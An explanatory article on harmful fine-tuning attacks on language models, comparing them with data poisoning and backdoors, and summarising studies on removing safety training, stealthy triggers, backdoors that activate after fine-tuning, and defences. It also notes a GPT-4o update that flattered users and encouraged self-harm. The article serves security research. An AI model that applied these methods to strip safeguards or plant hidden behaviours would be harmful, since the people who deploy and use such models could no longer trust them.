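# Harmful fine-tuning attacks: the attacker who controls the training and needs no stealth

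## Fine-tuning, safety training and threat models

In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone takes an AI model that its developer trained to refuse dangerous requests and trains it further so that it will help with them. The targets are mostly large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The attack is related to the better-known jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that it gets past the model's safeguards. A user has to repeat the jailbreak for each new request, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, so anyone with the changed copy can ask it harmful questions plainly and get answers.

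### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight or parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The network uses its weights to calculate, from the text it is given, a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run, copy or change it.

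The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and a program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is good at continuing text and has absorbed much of what its training text contained, including dangerous material. Post-training then shapes the base model for use, with less computation but a lot of human labour.

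Safety training is the part of post-training in which the developer tries to keep the model from assisting with harm. The developer may collect harmful questions, pair each with a safe answer and train the model to give those answers, or have people compare the model's replies and reward the model for the kind they prefer. A typical safe answer is a refusal, in which the model declines to help. After enough of this training, the model also refuses harmful questions that were not in the training data. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which suggests that a model that refuses a question could often still answer it.

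### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example is a prompt together with the answer that the trainer would like to see. The software runs the prompt through the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each successive word of that answer. From these probabilities it computes the loss, a single number for how far the model is from producing the answer. The usual loss is the average of −log p over the words, where p is the probability of each. A word at probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7, and a word at 0.01 about 4.6, so unlikely words dominate. The software then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way:

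new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate sets the size of each step, though practical training programs refine this rule. One step changes the model very little, but after hundreds or thousands of steps the desired answers become likely, and so do similar answers to similar prompts.

Fine-tuning can both add safety training to a model and remove it, by adjusting the same weights with different examples. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with a seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 that had no safety training, and trained it for safety on 1,000 examples in 50 passes. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of an ordinary task, telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, in 20 passes with a learning rate of 0.00001. Each run brought the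 loss on its own examples close to zero. When they replaced some of the film reviews with harmful questions and harmful answers, the model began answering harmful questions it had been trained to refuse, as other groups had already found in 2023.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices added beside the large ones in the network's layers. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that for GPT-3 it cuts the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000 and memory use to a third, with results about as good as full fine-tuning.

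### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

What a person can do to a model depends on where its weights are. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because most developers who publish weights publish neither the training data nor the training code. An attacker can fine-tune the model without either, and chooses the examples, the learning rate, the number of steps and every other part of the training.

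Tse and colleagues note that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, notice patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers can publish safety filters with the weights to screen the model's inputs and outputs, but a user who runs the model can leave them off. A thief who copies the weights of an unpublished model has the same freedom, so *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) treats theft and open release as one case, the "white box"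 setting.

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then queries the finished model. In the setup Huang and colleagues describe, the customer controls only the data. The provider chooses the training method and settings, can inspect or filter the data before training, and keeps serving the model afterwards, so it has several chances to notice that something is wrong.

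A provider can also withdraw hosted fine-tuning. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of services it is retiring, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that were new to it on 7 May 2026, and even active customers will be unable to start new training after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. These changes don't affect copies of other models that people keep on their own machines.

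### Measuring harm and usefulness

Researchers testing such attacks have to establish whether the model now helps with harmful tasks and whether it is still capable enough for that help to matter.

The most common measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of a fixed list of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's reply as a success. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model, and this choice can affect the rate more than anything else. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while a language model that graded how specific and convincing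 the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

An attack success rate means little unless the study also reports the judge and the number of tries. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries gets through. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries.

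Much recent work uses a graded score instead. StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, consists of 313 forbidden requests and an automatic grader, itself a language model. The grader decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

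(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The grader gives 0 to a refusal and to a reply that complies but is empty. If a reply is rated 4 and 5, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 1 and averaged, for a score of about 0.88. Souly and colleagues compared the grader with human raters on 1,361 replies. Its scores differed from the human scores by 0.08 on average, against 0.58 for a search for refusal phrases. Few of the jailbreaks had worked on the three models the team first chose, so to get enough harmful replies they added Dolphin, a version of Mixtral whose makers had trained away the safety behaviour.

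A high StrongREJECT score, though, shows only that a model is willing to help with harmful tasks and competent at fairly easy ones, not that it can supply rare expertise. StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would not endanger anyone.

The second measure, retained capability, is needed because large training steps on narrow data may remove much of a model's competence along with its refusals. Researchers often check for this with *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a test of knowledge and reasoning. It contains 12,032 exam questions in 14 fields, from mathematics to law. Most have ten possible answers, so guessing scores little more than 10%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model of the time, scored 41.0%.

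*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tests for attacks on open-weight models, combines the two measures. For each attack, Hossain and colleagues try many training settings and report the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. A model that began at 41.0% must still score at least 36.9%. Without this condition, some models scored as very harmful but had lost so much ability that their help might have been worthless. The threshold is rough, because the tests use 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions, and a score of 41% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about two percentage points. Hossain and colleagues also concede that not every attacker would insist on the condition. An attacker who wants only a stream of abuse, for example, might accept a less capable model.

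Studies of hosted fine-tuning often report a harmful score, which comes from a classifier that flags harmful replies, and fine-tune accuracy, which measures how well the model does the task the customer supposedly came for, such as sorting film reviews. Fine-tune accuracy is useful to a provider that wants to keep honest customers, but less useful for measuring what an attacker has gained.

### The parts of a threat model

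We can use these measures to judge a defence only after specifying the attacker. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do and what obstacles the attacker faces. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) divides the attacker's side of the model into a goal, knowledge (what the attacker can see) and capabilities (what the attacker can alter). For fine-tuning, it helps to split capabilities into access and limits, and to add what the defender controls.

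A thief wants to steal a bicycle locked to a rail outside a railway station. His goal is to get the bicycle in a condition fit to ride or sell. He has access to the outside of the lock, from the street. He might know the lock's make and its weak point. He is limited to tools that fit in a bag and the few minutes before someone notices him. The owner chooses the lock and where to leave the bicycle, and the station controls the cameras and the guard.

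Now suppose the thief instead cuts the rail, puts the bicycle in a van with the lock still on it, and drives to his own garage. He has the same goal and faces the same lock, but the cameras and the guard no longer matter. He can use tools as large and loud as he likes, and he can take all week. Only the strength of the lock and the limits of his tools and skill still protect the bicycle.

Threat models for fine-tuning differ in what limits the attacker. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker whose computing budget is too small to train a large model from scratch. That limit comes from the attacker's own resources, while others, such as the need for stealth, exist only because someone is watching. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) warned that an attacker who can alter the learning process is very powerful and hard to defend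 against. A person who has downloaded a model's weights runs that whole process on a machine of their choosing, so they have no one to hide the training from.

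## Why data poisoning and backdoors depend on stealth

Most attacks on a model's training give the attacker much less freedom than harmful fine-tuning does. In data poisoning, the attacker places harmful examples in data that somebody else will use to train a model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain sticker in a photograph or an odd string of characters in a prompt. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning data. In both attacks, the attacker depends on another person to train or deploy the model, and that person would reject the data or the model if they noticed the tampering.

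*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set out this division of roles when it introduced backdoors in neural networks. A user who cannot afford to train a network sends its design to a trainer, who returns the finished weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they test the network on held-out examples and accept it only if its accuracy reaches a target. The trainer may do anything during training, even set the weights by hand. The trainer has as much control as anyone has over a downloaded open-weight model, but must still hide the tampering because the user decides whether to deploy the network. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on a jointly trained model, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. They doubted that anyone would deploy such a model, since an ordinary test would reveal its poor performance.

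### The attacker's problem

We can write the attacker's task as an optimisation. Call the clean data D and the attacker's examples P. The attacker chooses P to

maximise B(θ), where θ = the weights that the victim's training produces from D and P together

subject to

size of P ≤ ρ × size of D

V(P, θ) ≤ τ

A(θ) ≥ a*

B is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The first limit keeps the poison to a small share, ρ, of the clean data. In the second, V is how suspicious the examples and the model look under whatever checks the victim runs, and τ is the level at which the victim would notice. The third keeps accuracy on ordinary inputs, A, from falling below a*, the floor that Gu and colleagues describe. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives a similar formula, in which the poisoned data must stay similar to the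 clean data and no example may change by more than a set amount.

An attacker can poison only a limited amount of data, partly because nobody can edit the whole web. Apart from that, these limits exist because someone other than the attacker can reject the data or the model.

The problem is also hard to solve because the attacker picks P but not θ, so evaluating one candidate set of examples exactly would take a complete training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) made the calculation practical for image classifiers by approximating the effect of the victim's training instead of running all of it.

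### Hiding the poisoned examples

The crudest way to poison an image classifier is to mislabel pictures, such as by marking dogs as cats. Anyone who looks through the data can spot this. A clean-label attack instead makes slight changes to the pixels and keeps every label one that a person would agree with.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows how to poison an image classifier with a correctly labelled picture. A classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to assign the picture to a class. The attacker chooses a target picture for the finished model to misclassify and a harmless picture from another class. They then adjust the harmless picture until its features nearly match the target's, while keeping it looking to a person like what its label describes. When the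 victim trains on the altered picture with its correct label, the model learns to put anything with those features in that class, including the target.

One such picture was enough when the victim reused an existing network and retrained only part of it. When the victim trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 pictures, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it. Overall accuracy did not drop.

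This concealment greatly limits the attack, which controls the answer for only one chosen picture, whereas mislabelled data could damage a whole class. The early versions also required complete knowledge of the victim's network, but later work relaxed that requirement. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisons that worked on networks the attacker had never seen, and *MetaPoison* succeeded against networks that the victim trained from scratch.

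### Hiding the trigger

A backdoor lets the attacker control the model's output on many inputs, because any input that contains the trigger activates it. The victim's tests miss the backdoor because the test examples don't contain the trigger.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is otherwise always dark, and gave the copies a false label. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of images with the lit pixel.

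They then used American street signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Keeping the trigger secret makes the backdoor less convenient for the attacker to use. The backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears in the model's input, so the attacker has to insert it or choose one that will appear there without their help. A common trigger would activate the backdoor by accident and expose the attack, while a very strange one might attract attention. The backdoor must also be precise, so researchers often test it on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

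### Hiding the loss of quality

In the street-sign example, the honest network averaged 90.0% accuracy on ordinary signs. The three backdoored versions averaged 89.3% with a yellow square as the trigger, 87.1% with a picture of a bomb and 90.2% with a picture of a flower. These averages are close enough to the honest network's that a user who applied the accuracy floor only to the average might accept any of the three. But in the version with the bomb, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each type of sign would probably have noticed.

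Gu and colleagues also measured the trade-off between a strong backdoor and good ordinary performance. They simulated a user who retrained part of the backdoored American network to recognise Swedish signs. A clean network retrained the same way scored 72.7% on ordinary Swedish signs. The backdoored one scored 74.9%, falling to 61.6% when the trigger was present. To strengthen the backdoor before handing the network over, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Multiplying by 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it. Multiplying by 100 reduced it to 30.8% and 59.4%. An attacker who wanted only the strongest effect would choose 100, but a user who expected about 73% would probably reject that network.

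How much quality a given amount of poison destroys is a harder question for language models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different poisoned shares, ε, and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

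Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Standard theory predicts a = 2. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a valley the height grows with the square of the distance. Reducing the poison tenfold would then reduce the damage a hundredfold, and the accuracy floor would hardly trouble an attacker who uses little poison.

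Halder and colleagues, however, found that the exponents relating damage to the amount of poison were not whole numbers and shifted with model size and training length. In a simplified model where rare examples carry much of the information, they derived exponents below 2, and in one regime below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, using a tenth of the poison would reduce the damage only about threefold. They corrupted the text at random and in larger amounts than a backdoor needs, so the result applies to indiscriminate poison. A carefully made backdoor may do much less damage.

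### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Earlier work on poisoning a language model's pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they are harder to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), an attacker who needed 0.1% would have to control 260 million tokens.

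Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They tried to make each model write normally until a trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

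The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team counted the attack as a success if it raised the perplexity of the model's output by 50, and the increases exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

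Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and the model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar one.

These results suggest that the limit on the share of poison hinders the attacker less as models grow. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoor would survive the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

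In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a more dangerous attack and carried the experiment through the later stages of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could replace that program at any time without altering the model again.

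The study compared two triggers and two kinds of poisoned document. One trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's machines without the attacker doing anything. Some of the poisoned documents imitated a conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical texts, such as a note on a software change, and stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

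After all the later training, the 4-billion-parameter agent performed as follows, where a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command:

| Trigger | Imitated conversations | Ordinary-looking texts |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Unusual punctuation | 0.0% | 10.5% |

The documents that were harder for a filter to recognise worked far better, so making the poison inconspicuous did not weaken the attack here. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations may overwrite a learned pattern of reply but not something the model has learned as a fact. The less conspicuous trigger also did better, but that comparison is harder to interpret because the triggers also differed in where they appeared. The file path was part of the user's own request, while the punctuation was in extra text attached to an unrelated task.

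The poison did not noticeably reduce quality. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

The amount of poison mattered much more than in the gibberish experiments. Hu and colleagues reduced it only for the punctuation trigger, with one training run at each level. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest level was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had needed, and the highest was about 500,000. The number of documents a backdoor needs therefore seems to depend heavily on what it has to do. An attacker may still be able to poison half a million documents, however. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker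 could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, enough to poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

Larger models appear easier to poison. With the file path and the ordinary-looking texts, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence for backdoors suggestive but inconclusive. Of the four GPT models they tried, only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor to a moderate degree, and only when 2% of the examples were poisoned.

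### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data tends to gradually remove backdoors, so users often regard it as a safeguard. Some attackers could make it the trigger instead, by publishing a model that behaves well but becomes harmful once somebody fine-tunes it for an innocent purpose. The fine-tuner is then the victim, whereas in a harmful fine-tuning attack the fine-tuner is the attacker.

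Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built such models by simulating the victim's fine-tuning. At each step of their own training, they made a temporary copy of the model and fine-tuned it for 50 steps on a general set of instructions. They measured how far the copy was from behaving harmfully, then adjusted the original to reduce that distance. A second term in the loss kept the original close to a benign model, and a third added random noise to the weights so that the attack would not depend on one particular fine-tuning method.

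In one test, the hidden behaviour was a willingness to answer harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the tampered version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, answered 3.1% of them, compared with 4.4% for the untampered version. After the victim fine-tuned it on an ordinary dataset of general instructions, programming, mathematics or medicine, it answered between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset. The untampered version answered between 11.0% and 42.7% after the same fine-tuning.

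Hiding the attack made the model less capable. The tampered model scored 42.7% on a programming test, against 56.7% for the untampered version, and 56.4% against 68.5% on a test of school mathematics. A user who compared the two would see the difference, but someone who had only the tampered model might think it was just mediocre. The attack also sometimes failed. When Gloaguen and colleagues tried to make models insert an advertisement, it appeared in less than 1% of replies after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset similar to the one in the rehearsal, but in up to 65.3% after fine-tuning on other datasets.

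Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, did something similar with image classifiers, but kept a conventional trigger as well, a faint pattern added to the picture. They trained the published model to minimise

attack loss + λ₁ × quality loss + λ₂ × stealth loss

The first two terms measure how often the trigger fails and how badly the model handles ordinary pictures after a simulated fine-tuning. The third measures how far the published model's outputs differ from a clean model's before any fine-tuning. This replaces the limits in the attacker's problem with penalties, so the larger λ₂ is, the more effectiveness the attacker will give up to look normal.

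The attacker prepared the model with one large public collection of pictures, and the victim fine-tuned it on a different one. On a standard set of object photographs, the trigger worked 0.13% of the time before fine-tuning and 99.16% afterwards. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 95.64%, compared with 96.26% for a clean model. On the same photographs, the success rate of an older BadNets-style backdoor fell from 91.16% to 4.49% after fine-tuning.

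### What defenders look for

Every method of finding poison or a backdoor requires a defender who can inspect the training data, the finished weights, or the deployed model's inputs and outputs.

A defender who holds the data can search it for outliers. Some methods group examples by their features and discard those that fit badly with others of the same label. Other methods discard examples whose loss stays unusually high. Wang and Luan judge that most defences applied during training are largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy attacks, because the poisoned examples look statistically normal.

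Filtering is also difficult because the attacker needs so few poisoned documents that the filter has to catch nearly all of them. If 250 are enough, an attacker can get past a filter that removes 99% by posting 25,000. Souly and colleagues' gibberish should be fairly easy to find, since long runs of random tokens are rare in useful text, but Hu and colleagues' technical notes contain nothing so unusual.

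A defender who has the model's weights can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that would make the model assign any picture to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. Normally the patch has to cover much of the picture. If a tiny patch is enough for one class, it is probably close to a trigger that somebody planted. The search is much harder for language models, because the defender may not know what kind of trigger to look for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers that range from single tokens to long templates, topics and cues in another language.

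A backdoor can also show up in a model's activations, the values its neurons take as it processes an input. In the street-sign networks, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. A defender who has some triggered inputs can find such neurons by comparing the activations on those inputs with the activations on clean ones. Without triggered inputs, the defender can remove neurons that stay inactive on all clean inputs, but this risks removing useful ones.

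Another check, STRIP, runs while the model is in use. It also works on images, and tests whether the model's answer changes when each incoming picture is blended with several others. The answers vary for an ordinary picture, but stay the same for one that contains a strong trigger.

If a backdoor activates only after fine-tuning, a scan of the downloaded model comes too early to observe the behaviour. Li and colleagues report that their backdoor can evade existing detectors at that stage. The victim would have to test the model again after fine-tuning, and test for more than the new task, because a model that has learned mathematics may also have begun to answer harmful requests.

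Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the attacker's command. The operator can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only listed commands, or require a human to approve risky ones.

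## What changes when the attacker runs the fine-tuning

All of these checks need a defender who holds the data or the weights, or who can watch the model at work. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on their own machine faces no such defender. They choose the examples, run the training and question the finished model themselves. The argument that this attacker needs no stealth is short:

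1. Attackers accept a stealth constraint, a limit that makes the attack harder to notice, only because somebody who noticed could stop them.
2. In open fine-tuning, the attacker is also the trainer and the user, so nobody else has to accept the data or the model.
3. No defender sees the data, the training run or the finished model.
4. So no stealth constraint limits what the attacker puts in the data or does to the weights.

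The first premise is close to a definition. The second and third describe the attacker's situation, and the argument depends on both. An attacker who trains in private but hands the model to a victim still has to fool the victim, and one who trains for personal use on a watched machine may have to fool whoever is watching.

### The attack as a formula

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, states the attack formally. The attacker has a dataset D of harmful prompts X, each with a response Y that the attacker would like to get. θ[t] stands for the model's weights after t training steps, so θ[0] is the model as the attacker received it. The attacker looks for the weights that

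minimise the average of L(M_θ[t](X), Y) over the pairs (X, Y) in D

subject to

t ≤ T

M is the model, L is the loss on the harmful response, and T is the number of training steps the attacker can run. In practice, the attacker trains on harmful responses for all T steps and keeps the best version of the model produced during training.

An attacker who runs the fine-tuning does not have to limit the share of poisoned data, avoid looking suspicious or keep ordinary accuracy above a minimum, as a poisoner does. This attacker also sets the weights directly, whereas a poisoner picks examples and hopes that the victim's training will produce the right weights. Rosati and colleagues note that an attacker with full access can also change the model's architecture, the loss and the way the model generates text.

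The formula does leave something out. A model could reach a low loss by memorising the answers in D, and then be no help with any other harmful question. It could also lose much of its general ability on the way. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe the attacker's goal more fully, as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. The attacker's problem then becomes

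maximise H(θ)

subject to

cost of the attack ≤ T

C(θ) ≥ c*

H is how much the model helps with harmful requests, C is its general ability, and T now covers the whole budget. The floor c* is the lowest C at which the attacker would still want the model. It resembles the poisoner's accuracy floor, but the attacker sets it.

Zloczower and colleagues also stress that the developer commits to a defence before release, and the attacker then studies the released weights and decides how to train and for how long. They repeat an observation by other security researchers that few realistic attackers can run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000. A poisoner, by contrast, has to act before the victim trains and usually can't adjust the examples once training has started.

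### Timing, access and deception

Rosati and colleagues classify attacks on language models by when they happen, whether they involve training, and whether they need stealth. In their scheme, backdoor attacks happen during training, before release, and need stealth because the trigger has to stay hidden. Jailbreaks and similar attacks happen after release, while the model is in use. Harmful fine-tuning also happens after release, but it involves training and needs no stealth. The scheme is a good first approximation, though it overstates the importance of the release date.

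An attacker can also add a backdoor after a model is released. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a published model, alters its chat template and uploads the result for others to use. The template, a small component packaged with the model, arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. The attacker doesn't train the model or change its weights, but the attack works only if the people who download the file assume that nobody has altered it.

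Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted backdoors in published models by changing a tiny share of their weights. Although he had complete control of those weights, he still set a stealth constraint. On each of eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's next-word probabilities had to stay close to the original's, with an average KL divergence below 0.01. (KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical.) An altered version of Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters, passed with an average of 0.000015. An altered version of the much smaller GPT-2 failed with an average of 0.926. Tanveer warns that passing on eight prompts doesn't guarantee normal behaviour on others.

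Controlling the training does not remove the need for stealth, as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets* showed. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes backdoored weights for an unsuspecting developer to download and fine-tune. *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses the "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces a developer's genuine weights with it.

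In a model swap, the developer sees neither the data nor the training run, but the attack works only if the developer still believes that the file is its own. *AI Integrity* recommends defending against this with a checksum, a short code calculated from the weights file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who fine-tunes a copy for their own use, because that person already knows the weights have changed.

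Harmful fine-tuning can also happen before release, if a thief copies an unpublished model. Rosati and colleagues include this case in their threat model, even though they classify the attack as post-release.

Sorting attackers by access has a similar problem. Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who can slip examples into training data, read and change the weights, share a backdoored adapter (a small set of add-on weights, such as those LoRA produces), or only upload data to a fine-tuning service. The category for access to the weights includes both someone who plants a backdoor in a model for strangers to use and someone who removes a model's refusals for personal use.

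An attack needs stealth if the defender could stop it once they knew all about it. A developer who learned which training examples were poisoned would delete them, and a company that learned its model had a backdoor would stop using it. But if an attacker fine-tuned their own copy of a model and told the developer everything, the developer could do very little, because it can't change or recall a copy on somebody else's machine.

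By this test, an attacker who uses hosted fine-tuning usually does need stealth, because a customer who announced a plan to train a harmful model would probably lose the account. Rosati and colleagues include attackers who pay for training through a service that the defender runs, so their "no stealth" label is too broad.

Huang and colleagues suggest an unusual motive for such a customer, which is to frame the provider. The harmful answers would come from the provider's servers, so it could hardly deny responsibility. This attacker eventually wants publicity but has to avoid attention until the model is running. Huang and colleagues think customers more often upload harmful examples by accident, in which case nobody is trying to hide anything.

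The four kinds of attack compare as follows:

| | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Hosted fine-tuning | Open fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | The victim | The victim, or an attacker who passes the model on | The provider | The attacker |
| Who uses the model | The victim and its customers | The victim and its customers | The attacker, on the provider's servers | The attacker |
| Who is deceived | The victim | Whoever deploys the model | The provider | Nobody |
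| What limits the attacker | A small share of the data, the victim's checks, ordinary accuracy | A hidden trigger, normal behaviour without it | The provider's filters, settings, monitoring and prices | Compute, harmful data, skill, retained capability |
| Where a defender can act | The data, the training, the finished model | The data, the weights, the model's inputs and outputs | The data, the training, the finished model, every query | The model before release; afterwards, only the attacker's surroundings |

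### A comparison with 1,000 examples

Suppose a poisoner and an open attacker each have a training set of 1,000 examples for the same chat model. The poisoner is contributing to a set that a company will use. If the poisoner risks making 2% of it harmful, that is 20 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted through fine-tuning data, assumes a share below 1%, or at most nine examples. The open attacker can make all 1,000 harmful.

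Training programs usually process examples in small batches, one per step. In the open attacker's run, every example is harmful. In the poisoner's run, only 2% are, so a batch of ten contains an average of 0.2 harmful examples, and the chance that it contains none is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

The poisoner also has less freedom over what the examples contain. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, the poisoner wants the data to pass an audit, so the answers in the poisoned examples have to look harmless. They teach the model to agree to harmful requests that contain the trigger, and the model has to supply the harmful content itself. The training set also pairs harmful requests that lack the trigger with refusals, so that the model keeps refusing such requests. An open attacker can write out complete harmful answers and needs neither a trigger nor the extra refusals.

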